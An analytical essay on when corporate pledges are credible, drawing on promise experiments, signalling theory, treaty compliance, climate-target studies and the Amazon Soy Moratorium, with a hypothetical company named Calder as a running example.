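Workers may have kept their promises because the experimenters could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to rule this out, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Promises on the go* (2023), German students at a cafeteria received €4, and 63% of those who promised to pay back at least half did so, even though there was no foreseeable penalty for breaking the promise, compared with 22% of a control group who simply chose whether to return money.

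A promise may predict good behaviour without causing it. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* describes a trust game in which people who made promises were more trustworthy even when the experimenters never delivered their messages. But when the experimenters allowed only messages that contained no promise, average trustworthiness did not fall. The people who made promises in that game seem to have been more trustworthy already. That link is enough for an outsider trying to judge whether a pledger is trustworthy, but it gives no reason to think that an opportunist would behave better if made to promise.

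### Keeping one's own word and someone else's

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who expects them to. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested this against the simpler idea that people dislike breaking their word. Vanberg had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs, and most promised to be generous if they were picked to decide. The computer then picked one student from each pair to make much the same choice as the worker above, in euros. In half the pairs, it also swapped the other student for a stranger from another pair. Only the deciders knew about the swap, and they could read the stranger's earlier chat.

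Deciders who had made a promise kept it 73% of the time when they still had the same partner. When they instead faced a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, they were generous only 54% of the time, about as often as deciders who had made no promise. These strangers expected generosity just as much as the original partners did, so the drop suggests that deciders cared about more than disappointing people.

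This suggests that people feel bound by their own word much more than by someone else's, but later evidence is mixed. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found that expectations matter. When only one side can send a message, as with most corporate pledges, people have honoured strangers' promises nearly as often as their own.

### When a free pledge is bad news

Promises to charities are often much less reliable. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, asked people at a Californian university to give $5 to a charity for poor households in Africa. Some had to give at once or refuse, and 31% gave. Others had to either refuse or say they would like to give the following week, when they would make a final decision. About 65% made this pledge, but 47% of the pledgers backed out, so only about 35% of the group gave.

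A third group could give at once, pledge or refuse. About 21% gave immediately and 48% pledged, and 71% of the pledgers who received no thank-you email later backed out. Pledges were less reliable here because the most willing donors had already given. Similarly, a company's promise to stop selling a product in five years is more suspicious if the company could stop today than if it could not.

Other pledgers made the same pledge but did receive a thank-you email that day, which showed them that someone had noticed it. In the group that could have given at once, the email cut the share who backed out from 71% to 48%, although the difference was only borderline significant. Those who received the email also reported more pressure to donate.

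### From students to companies

A company's promise usually outlasts the person who made it. If Calder's chief executive promises not to sell to a certain customer and then leaves, the successor faces people who expect the company to keep a promise someone else made, somewhat like Vanberg's deciders after the swap. The comparison isn't exact, because a new chief executive also inherits the company's name and reputation, and may have helped write the promise. But a change of leadership is a good reason to rely less on a pledge that rests only on personal conscience.

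Pledges written by committees may also bind people less. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the handwritten notes with a ready-made promise that players could either send or withhold. Players then behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. A standard paragraph that lawyers have approved and dozens of companies have signed looks more like the ready-made promise than the handwritten note. A committee also lets each member feel only partly responsible for what happens later.

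The stakes are also higher for companies. Keeping the promise cost Charness and Dufwenberg's workers $4, while a manager may have to turn down millions and explain the decision to shareholders. On the other hand, the experiments removed most of the practical reasons to keep a promise, such as the hope of doing business with the same people again, and companies have many such reasons. The experiments show that costless promises can be informative, but we can learn little from their percentages about how often companies keep theirs.

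### How a free pledge gains force later

Suppose Calder promises never to sell software for tracking union organisers. Nobody has asked for any, so the promise costs nothing. Three years later, a retailer offers Calder a contract for such software, which would bring in $5 million in profit.

The promise lets employees who oppose the deal point out that Calder said it would never do this, instead of having to persuade their managers that the deal is wrong. A journalist has a simpler story too, because a broken promise is easier to demonstrate than an unethical sale. A customer that chose Calder because of the promise may be able to sue it for misrepresentation. If exposure would cost Calder $10 million in resignations, lost customers and legal fees, Calder can expect to lose money by breaking the promise once the chance of exposure is above 50%, even though the promise was free to make.

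Christensen and Christensen (2025), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, argue that talk about sustainability can have effects of its own, even when a company does not yet do what it says. Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib (2025) examine how far investors can curb false green claims by penalising companies afterwards. Such penalties depend on someone noticing the broken promise and caring about it. Yao and Zhao cite research finding that markets and the media hardly react when companies miss their climate targets.

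The wording also matters, because employees can't hold Calder to a promise as vague as "value safety". A precise free pledge is slightly better evidence of commitment than a vague one, because an opportunist that expects a tempting offer will prefer vague language, though one that expects no such offer has no reason to avoid precision.

Calder could also withdraw the promise before signing the contract, but that would warn employees and customers while they still had time to object.

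## Does an earlier sacrifice predict that a pledge will hold?

A company that has already given up income for a promise is in one respect more trustworthy than one that has only talked, because the loss of income deters some of the companies that care least. This effect is called selection. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 companies were committed, but among the 44 that made a costly refusal, 30 were committed, which is 68%.

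But the lost income also gives a company a continuing reason to break its pledge. After refusing its large customer, Calder could get the sales back by changing its mind, and the more revenue it is giving up, the more it would gain. A company that has pledged not to sell a product that has no buyers doesn't have this incentive.

Suppose Calder is committed, so its owners value keeping the promise at $70 million, and breaking it would cost another $50 million in lost customers, recruits and goodwill. Calder then keeps its promise as long as the profit from breaking it is below $120 million. If selling to the customer again would bring in profit worth $100 million, Calder still refuses. If the customer's budget grows by half and that profit rises to $150 million, Calder resumes sales, even though its owners value the promise as much as before. An opportunist would lose only the $50 million,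 so it would resume sales for any profit above that.

Calder's limit can also fall. If the public loses interest and the reputation is worth only $20 million, the limit drops to $90 million, and Calder accepts the $100 million it used to refuse. If new owners place no value on the promise, the limit is just the value of the reputation. The income Calder has already lost isn't part of the limit, because Calder can't recover it by keeping or breaking the promise.

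### The hardest test so far

When Calder turns down $100 million, outsiders learn that its limit was at least $100 million that day, but not whether it was $105 million or $500 million.

How much this helps them predict Calder's response to a larger temptation depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they thought Calder's limit was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $300 million. The refusal rules out the bottom third of that range, so the chance that Calder would also refuse $150 million rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance for $250 million rises from 17% to 25%. But if they knew that every company's limit was either $50 million or $120 million, the refusal would prove that Calder's was $120 million, so it would still give in at $150 million.

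The minimum is even lower if the reward for pledging came early. Suppose the announcement brought Calder $80 million in new business that it will keep whatever it does later. Giving up $100 million then shows only that Calder valued the promise at $20 million or more.

Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, give a formal version of the argument. In their model, a company is either strong or weak and decides in each period whether to continue some costly good behaviour or quit permanently. A strong company always continues. A weak one continues only if that is worthwhile, which depends on its reputation and on business conditions that vary randomly and are visible to everyone. The reputation of a company that hasn't quit depends only on what outsiders believed at the start and the worst conditions it has come through.

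In one of the paper's numerical versions, conditions average 1. Suppose outsiders initially give a company a 30% chance of being strong. While conditions stay above about 0.41, every weak company continues, so outsiders learn nothing. If conditions then fall to 0.2, about 73% of weak companies quit, and outsiders raise their estimate for a company that continues to 61%. If conditions are 0.3 in the next period, the estimate stays at 61%. Some weak companies would have quit at 0.3 if it had come first, but a weak company that continued at 0.2 has a better reputation to protect and will certainly continue at 0.3.

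A company that has kept a pledge through one terrible year may deserve more trust than one that has kept it through 20 comfortable ones. Gryglewicz and Kolb apply their model to oil companies and predict that some will cut their green projects when oil prices reach historic lows. For a company that refuses to sell something, the hardest year is one when that business is booming or the rest of the company is short of money. However, strong companies never quit in the model, while even Calder's committed owners have a limit, so the model overstates how far a company that has kept its pledge can be trusted.

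### Good behaviour while the stakes are small

Some opportunists keep small promises so that they can profit from breaking a large one. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only that other party's actions can show that they are reliable, so even a hostile party has a reason to be accurate and helpful for a while. They build a reputation and then exploit it when enough is at stake.

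Suppose Calder is opportunistic and its reputation is worth $50 million. In each of five years, it gets a $10 million offer to break its promise and refuses, as a committed company would. Outsiders who initially thought there was a 30% chance that Calder was committed should still think so after the fifth refusal. In the sixth year the offer is worth $80 million, and Calder takes it. By then it has given up $50 million, but no single offer it refused was large enough to distinguish an opportunistic company from a committed one.

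One response is to raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who may be biased. The adviser stops being candid once the decision-maker has shown bias, so a biased decision-maker may act impartially at first to keep getting good advice. If the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both is to start with minor decisions and move on to more important ones. A biased decision-maker may reveal its bias at each step, so a decision-maker who has shown none becomes more credible. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster their importance should grow. But the last decision is the most important, and by then a biased decision-maker has no future advice to protect.

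*How to Lie If You Must* (2025), which tests a model of deception on data from an online experiment, calls this kind of preparation "strategic honesty". The cycle can also repeat. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a rule under which a sender tells the truth until its credibility reaches an upper threshold, then deceives until its credibility falls below a lower one. If the thresholds are 70% and 40%, a credibility of 55% alone doesn't show whether the sender is telling the truth and rising toward 70% or deceiving and falling toward 40%.

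### Costs that fall on the promise-breaker

A penalty for breaking a pledge can make the pledger keep it when past losses can't. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared sunk costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, with tied hands, as when the public will punish leaders for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

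The table shows how the distinction applies to Calder when it faces a temptation worth $150 million. In each row after the first, Calder adds something worth $40 million to its refusal.

| What Calder adds to its refusal ($ million) | Limit | Gain from selling again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 150 | Breaks |
| Spends 40 on advertising the pledge | 120 | 150 | Breaks |
| Agrees to pay a penalty of 40 if it sells | 160 | 150 | Keeps |
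| Leaves 40 with a trustee, who returns it only if Calder keeps the pledge | 160 | 150 | Keeps |
| Disbands the team that served the customer, which would cost 40 to rebuild | 120 | 110 | Keeps |

The advertising might impress outsiders, but it helps keep Calder to its word only if it also makes a breach more embarrassing. Disbanding the team helps because Calder would have to spend money to reverse it. Real actions often combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. When one action does both, bluffing becomes possible, contrary to Fearon's result.

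A large enough penalty makes even an opportunist keep its promise. An opportunist whose reputation is worth $50 million would break the promise for $100 million, but not if a $60 million penalty raised its total loss to $110 million. Outsiders who are sure that someone will collect the penalty can rely on the promise without knowing whether the company is an opportunist. But the penalty may also hold Calder to a promise that no longer makes sense, for example if the shunned customer has stopped doing what Calder objected to.

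Lost revenue can't replace a penalty for breaking the pledge, because it is an installment cost that Calder can stop paying by deciding to sell. Quek notes that such installments may need support from tied hands, meaning a penalty for backing out. A refusal to sell can therefore be good evidence of commitment on the day of the announcement and still need a penalty to enforce it.

CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023) defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if it backs down. By that definition, lost revenue alone doesn't make a refusal to sell a costly signal, because backing down would bring the revenue back. The refusal is a costly signal if backing down would also embarrass the company or bring a penalty. The brief's examples for AI are test facilities (a sunk cost), continuing verification of AI systems (an installment cost) and investment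 in interpretable models (a reducible cost), all of which a company could take on without turning away customers.

In 2021 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, arranged a $4.4 billion line of credit on which it would pay more to borrow if it missed targets on the environment, diversity and other matters, according to Legal Planet's *Making Corporate Commitments Credible*. But BlackRock had made little use of the credit line, so the incentive may have been weak. If missing the targets added 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate, for example, the penalty would be $2.2 million a year with the whole line in use and close to nothing with none in use. *Making Corporate Commitments Credible* argues that the trouble of setting up the arrangement was itself a sign of commitment, but this is weak evidence if the penalty is small enough that an opportunist would accept it too.

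Even a serious penalty may not stay large enough to deter a broken pledge. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that even an aggressive government must expect to lose more than it gains by breaking such a commitment. Otherwise it could pretend to be restrained until it had the technology. They give two reasons why present behaviour may be a poor guide to future behaviour. In a "power shift", the gains from breaking the commitment grow so much that earlier losses look trivial. In a "type shift", the people in charge are replaced or change their minds. Calder faces the same problems on a smaller scale when its customer's budget grows or its founder sells the company.

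Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make breaking the commitment difficult or impossible. If Calder permanently gave up the only rights that let it sell a product, it would hardly matter whether it still cared about the promise later. Few companies go this far, partly because they couldn't reverse the decision if it turned out to be a mistake.

### How believable people find each kind of cost

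Quek tested how the four kinds of cost affect people's beliefs in online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

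| Average rating | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: X has paid and can't recover the money | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: X pays only if it doesn't carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment: X will pay over time whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid and gets the money back if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

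High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made the threat more believable than no cost. For installment costs, the difference between high cost and no cost could be chance. A low cost made the threat more believable only if X could get the money back. In the other three experiments, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, though those differences could also be chance. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have done more. Similarly, if a company makes a small, well-publicised sacrifice, people may wonder whether it was willing to give up any more.

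The ratings are safer to compare within an experiment (along a row) than between experiments (down a column). The threat with no cost was the same threat in all four experiments, but its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. The wording seems to have affected the ratings a great deal.

If people judge companies as they judged Country X, lost revenue may not persuade them much, because most of the loss falls in the future. Calder might gain more trust by also leaving a deposit with a trustee. But the experiments measured what people believed about an imaginary country, not whether any of these costs makes a threat or promise more likely to hold. In earlier games with real payments, which Quek also describes, senders assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were as likely to back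 down without the costly signal as with it.

### Why easy promises have good records

Comparing how often companies keep costly and costless pledges can make the less reliable kind look more reliable, because many pledges are never tested. Suppose 100 companies make a costless pledge, and 30 of them are committed to it. Only 10 of the 100, a representative sample, ever get an offer to break it, worth $100 million each. The three committed companies among those 10 refuse and the seven opportunists accept. The other 90 companies keep their pledge without being tested, so the success rate is 93%.

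If all 44 companies that made a costly pledge face an offer of $100 million, the 30 committed companies refuse and the 14 opportunists accept, so the success rate is 68%. Among companies that faced the offer, 68% of those with a costly pledge kept it, compared with only 30% of those with a costless one, even though costless pledges appear far more reliable.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem about international treaties. Other scholars had found that governments generally comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties require only modest changes from what governments would have done anyway, so governments have little to gain by cheating. They call the size of the required change a treaty's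 depth.

They compare the mistake to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals may play no more wrong notes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music.

In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the treaty for a time. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, a threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts require a longer punishment because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. With an interest rate of 5%, even the threat of abandoning the treaty forever can't deter cheating if the cut is more than about 37%.

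Several treaties fit the argument. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, which closely matched both sides' existing plans. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made it easier to punish violations. By contrast, the naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was ambitious but had weak enforcement, and several of them broke it. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

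Downs and colleagues concede that there are exceptions, deep agreements that have lasted without much enforcement. The START treaty cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. But they question whether this was as great a sacrifice as it looks, because the Soviet system that had built up the arsenal was disappearing. Similarly, a company that gives up a product just before demand for it collapses may keep its pledge because it is sacrificing little.

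A fair comparison of pledges therefore needs an estimate of what each company could have gained by breaking its word. A careless estimate could make the comparison circular by treating every kept pledge as easy to keep and every broken one as hard. To avoid this, it helps to estimate the gain from market prices, rival bids or the company's own forecasts before checking whether it kept its word.

### Screening or constraint

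Even if those who make costly pledges behave better under the same temptation, the pledge may not be the cause. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments agree not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Governments that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions than those that hadn't. But they already differed in ways that made them more likely to comply, and once von Stein allowed for this, accepting the rule seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied with a different method, comparing governments that had been similar beforehand, and still found that the rule constrained those that accepted it.

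A pledge that only screens identifies companies that already intend to behave well, which may be good enough for a customer choosing a supplier today. But if those intentions change, for instance under a new chief executive, only a pledge that constrains the company can still influence its behavior.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) used records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether those that demanded more sacrifice lasted longer. They counted the demands each commune made on its members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or personal possessions. These demands resemble lost revenue in that members bore them for as long as they stayed and could escape them by leaving. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but there was no such link among secular communes.

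If rules that demanded sacrifice worked only by keeping out people who weren't serious, they should have helped secular communes too. One explanation is that members of religious communes regarded the rules as sacred, so they didn't keep questioning whether each one was worthwhile. Shared rituals may also have strengthened their attachment over time. Secular communes had to defend their rules by their practical benefits, which members could decide were too small. In Calder's terms, attachment may have risen with sacrifice among the religious members but not the secular ones.

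The comparison doesn't prove that strict rules made religious communes last. A commune with unusually devoted members could both demand more of them and survive longer, and one that lasted for decades had more time to add rules. A commune surviving is also not quite the same as a company keeping a particular promise. Still, most companies are more like the secular communes. Their directors have to explain to shareholders why a refusal is worth its cost, perhaps every year.

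## Do companies keep environmental and social pledges, and does the cost matter?

Companies have made thousands of pledges to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and enough deadlines have passed for researchers to check whether they were met. Lu and colleagues studied 1,041 companies that had reported their 2020 targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from businesses. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought.

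Of the 1,041 companies, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 published no result. The success rate is 88% among companies with a known outcome, but only 61% if every missing result was a failure. Some of the 320 had set targets for their total emissions, so Lu and colleagues could work out the result from the emissions these companies disclosed. By that calculation, about 63% of them missed. If the same was true of all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

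Some of the missing companies seem to have replaced their old target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and others seem to have dropped a target they didn't expect to meet. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year. The airline had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Outsiders couldn't tell from the new promises whether Finnair had kept the old one.

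Companies that missed their targets drew little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged it. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. The media covered three of the failures, and all three companies had already admitted them. On average, companies that failed suffered no significant fall in their share prices, press coverage or environmental ratings. But companies had gained better press coverage and ratings when they first announced their targets, so an opportunistic company could benefit from announcing a target and expect almost no penalty for missing it.

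Shares of Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the companies whose failures made the news, fell by about 6% and 4% relative to the market in the days around the articles. Two cases are too few to establish that the articles caused the falls. If they did, investors punished companies that had been honest about failing but not those that kept quiet.

### Do companies pollute less after they pledge?

A company can miss its target and still cut its emissions more than it would have without one. In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) looked at companies' emissions rather than whether they met their targets. They used a language model to search 44,605 news articles about American public companies from 2005 to 2023 for new, specific commitments to cut emissions, and found 7,166 pledges by 1,528 companies. One year after its first pledge, a company's emissions were about 9% lower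 than those of comparable companies that had not pledged. After five years, they were 14% lower.

Bauer and colleagues do not claim that the pledges caused the cuts. A power company may plan for years to close its coal plants, then pledge to cut emissions just before the closures begin. Investors can still use the pledge to predict the company's emissions, even if it would have cut them anyway. In the terms used earlier for treaties, the pledge screens companies but may not constrain them.

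Two people checked 1,000 of the articles and agreed with only 76 of the 143 that the language model had labelled as pledges. Bauer and colleagues argue that random labelling errors would make the measured effects smaller than the true ones. Newer models gave similar results for share prices.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, examined listed companies around the world from 2005 to 2019. They used commitments recorded by CDP and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' targets are consistent with climate science. They too found that companies cut their emissions after committing, but the effect on the total emissions of all listed companies was small, partly because the companies that committed tended to have low emissions already.

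High emitters that did commit often chose weaker targets, such as cutting emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. A company can meet such a target while polluting more. If it cuts emissions per dollar of sales by 20% and its sales grow by 50%, its total emissions rise by 20%.

The two studies disagree about which companies pledge. Bauer and colleagues found that large, heavily polluting companies were more likely to pledge, even compared with others in the same industry. Their data came from news articles. To find out why the studies disagree, they repeated the analysis using CDP's records for American companies only and got the same result. The studies therefore probably disagree because one covers American companies and the other a worldwide sample.

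The 14% fall in emissions and the number of missed or missing targets are easier to reconcile. If a company promises to cut its emissions by 30% but cuts them by 14% while similar companies cut nothing, Lu and colleagues would count a failure and Bauer and colleagues a substantial reduction. A company that promises a 5% cut it would have made anyway meets its target without doing anything extra. Such easy targets can raise the success rate, just as shallow treaties have good compliance records.

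Lu and colleagues found that companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them. This is evidence against the idea that companies missed their targets because they aimed too high. But companies may choose ambitious targets when they already expect large cuts, so the finding doesn't show how a reluctant company would do if investors pushed it into the same target.

All of these studies also rely on figures that companies report or data firms estimate. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because a company can cut its own emissions by selling a dirty factory to someone who keeps running it. Bauer and colleagues discuss research by Berg and others that found companies often reduce their reported emissions this way. The buyer then gets the factory's revenue along with its emissions, and total emissions may not fall.

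### Pledges to treat people well

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who signed it committed to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no targets, and it is hard to think of an ordinary business decision that would clearly violate it.

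In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the board of directors had not approved it. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company was run would normally have asked the board. The executives may have sincerely believed their companies already treated everyone well, but even then the pledge required nothing new.

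In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. Signatories tend to be very large, and a company with more sites has more chances to break a rule and more inspectors looking for violations, so the comparison depends on how well it allows for size. It is also better evidence of which companies signed than of whether signing changed anything. But it gives an outsider no reason to trust a company more because its chief executive signed.

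The United Nations Global Compact asks a little more of its members, who commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption and report on their progress every year, but nobody independently verifies what they do. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Berliner and Prakash followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and separated superficial improvements from costly, fundamental ones. Members improved only on the superficial measures and did worse than non-members on the costly ones.

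This separation matters because one promise can cover both kinds of act. Adopting a human rights policy costs much less than dropping a supplier that mistreats its workers, and a company that only adopts the policy can truthfully report progress. A single score for social responsibility might rise even if the company's treatment of workers had not changed. The study is consistent with companies keeping the cheap parts of their promises and skipping the expensive ones, although companies with poor records may also have had the most to gain from joining.

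### What did keeping these pledges cost?

Few studies of corporate pledges measure their cost directly. None of the climate studies above calculated what each company spent or gave up to keep its pledge. Most of the pledges they examined also didn't require giving up revenue, because a company can usually cut emissions by buying cleaner equipment and keep selling the same products. About 88% of the articles about pledges that Bauer and colleagues found described new investments, while fewer than 2% described selling polluting assets. These studies are therefore better evidence about whether companies keep expensive pledges than about whether they give up revenue.

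Share prices indirectly measure a pledge's net cost. Bauer and colleagues found that a company's shares rose by an average of 0.14% to 0.21% on the day of a pledge, and by about 0.33% if it was the company's first. For a company worth $10 billion, those gains are between $14 million and $33 million. Analysts did not raise their earnings forecasts for the companies, so investors most likely accepted a lower return on shares they now saw as greener or less exposed to climate regulation.

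On average, then, investors expected these pledges to leave shareholders better off. A company that cared only about its share price would also have had a reason to make one, so the cost of these pledges can't explain why they were informative. The reason may be that it is hard to announce a specific investment plan without having one. Pledges with no details about how the company would cut emissions produced no significant rise in share prices, but the estimate was so imprecise that their true effect could have been as large as that of the detailed pledges.

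A company's industry is another rough guide to the cost of cutting emissions. A bank can cut much of its emissions by changing its electricity supplier, while a cement maker may have to rebuild its plants. The table divides the companies Lu and colleagues studied by whether their industry's emissions were above or below the median.

| Outcome of 2020 target | Low-emission industries | High-emission industries |
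|---|---|---|
| Met | 249 (70%) | 384 (56%) |
| Missed | 19 (5%) | 69 (10%) |
| No result published | 90 (25%) | 230 (34%) |

Companies did worse where cutting emissions was probably more expensive, as one would expect if cost tempts companies to give up. These companies were also more likely to stop reporting. In the energy industry, only two companies had a known failure, but about 39% published no result, so counting only known failures would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

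A study of small businesses found more direct signs of cost. In 2018 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began letting people raising money for a project add a section on their environmental commitments, such as using recycled materials. The site introduced the option in some product categories before others, so researchers could compare categories with and without it. They analysed 173,874 projects from 2016 to 2021, according to George Mason University's *Sustainability commitments have serious consequences*. About a third of creators made a commitment once they could. Their projects were 13.2% more likely to get funded, but also cost more and took longer to deliver.

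Yi Cao, one of the researchers, concluded that the commitments were not cheap talk. The delays and extra costs do suggest that many creators changed their materials or methods, because a creator who had only written a paragraph about recycling would have had no reason to deliver late. This evidence doesn't depend on what creators said about themselves, but it leaves open whether the commitments were costly overall. A creator who raises more money because of a promise may end up with more money even after paying for recycled packaging, and the creators who expected to gain most were presumably the most likely to promise.

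### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium is the best-documented pledge that did require companies to refuse business. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Two months later, trade associations whose members bought about 90% of the soy grown there pledged not to buy soy from newly cleared land. The pledge was initially for two years, but they kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. They also changed the ban to cover land cleared after July 2008 instead of July 2006.

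A promise like this would be hard to verify from a trader's accounts, because soybeans from newly cleared land look the same as any others. The traders, environmental groups and government agencies therefore formed a working group that checked the land itself. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Each year the group commissioned maps of soy fields in the main growing districts and compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation. It used a public land registry to identify the owner of any field planted on newly cleared land, and sometimes sent people to visit. The traders then had to check potential suppliers against a list of farms that had broken the rules.

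According to Rausch's case study in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, these checks covered districts with about 98% of the region's soy area in the 2018/19 season. They included only clearings larger than 25 hectares, so a farmer could have avoided detection by clearing less.

The rule also applied only to the field where the soy grew. If a farmer cut down forest elsewhere on the same property to graze cattle, the traders could still buy the soy without breaking their promise as written. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso, the main soy-growing state, had illegally cleared forest while the moratorium was in force. The traders had excluded only 115 farms for violating it.

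Even so, farmers in the Amazon largely stopped clearing forest to plant soy. Gibbs and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the growth in soy fields came from newly cleared forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%, although soy fields had grown by 1.3 million hectares in the meantime. In the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region outside the moratorium, 11% to 23% of each year's growth in soy fields from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

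The moratorium wasn't the only cause of the change, since the Brazilian government was also creating reserves and punishing illegal clearing in those years. To isolate the moratorium's effect, Heilmayr and colleagues first compared Amazon land suitable for soy with land that wasn't. After 2006, yearly deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the suitable land. Falling crop prices could also have caused this, so they made the same comparison in nearby parts of the Cerrado, which the moratorium didn't cover, and found a difference of 0.42 points. After adjusting for other differences between the regions, they estimated that the moratorium reduced yearly deforestation by 0.66 points.

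The soy moratorium led to an estimated 35% less deforestation than expected without it, saving about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years. The margin of error is about half of that in either direction. The moratorium accounted for an estimated quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Amazon. The study found no sign that it had pushed clearing into nearby areas, but couldn't rule out effects further away.

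The effect depended on enforcement. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant fall in deforestation where the working group did not monitor fields and farmers had not registered their land. Where the group monitored fields and farmers had registered, deforestation fell by about 1.5 points a year. Registration had no significant effect in places the moratorium didn't cover. Farmers thus seem to have responded to the risk of losing their buyers, and the traders' announcement alone would probably have achieved little.

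### What the traders gave up

The moratorium required traders to give up revenue, but probably not much. Heilmayr and colleagues report that the working group had found 64,316 hectares of soy planted in violation, about 1.4% of the region's soy. That figure understates the business the traders gave up, because without the moratorium farmers would have planted more soy on newly cleared land. But the traders had plenty of other soy to buy. Amazon production rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School, as farmers planted old pastures instead of clearing forest.

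*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received under the moratorium and those in nearby areas outside it. The traders also expanded in the Amazon while it was in force. They shared the cost of monitoring, and the promise helped protect them from boycotts and reassure foreign buyers, so their net cost may have been close to zero or negative. The traders kept the promise for nearly 20 years, which is good evidence that they could carry out an unusually well-monitored pledge, but weak evidence that they would sacrifice much for the forest.

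Mato Grosso then made the moratorium more expensive to keep by passing a law to end tax incentives for participating companies from January 2026. Farmers there had long complained that the moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Reuters' *Soy trading firms to abandon Amazon protection pact in Brazil* (2025) cites a preliminary report by state auditors that put the traders' incentives at 4.7 billion reais from 2019 to 2024 (about $840 million, or $140 million a year). ADM and Bunge each received about 1.5 billion reais, or roughly $45 million a year.

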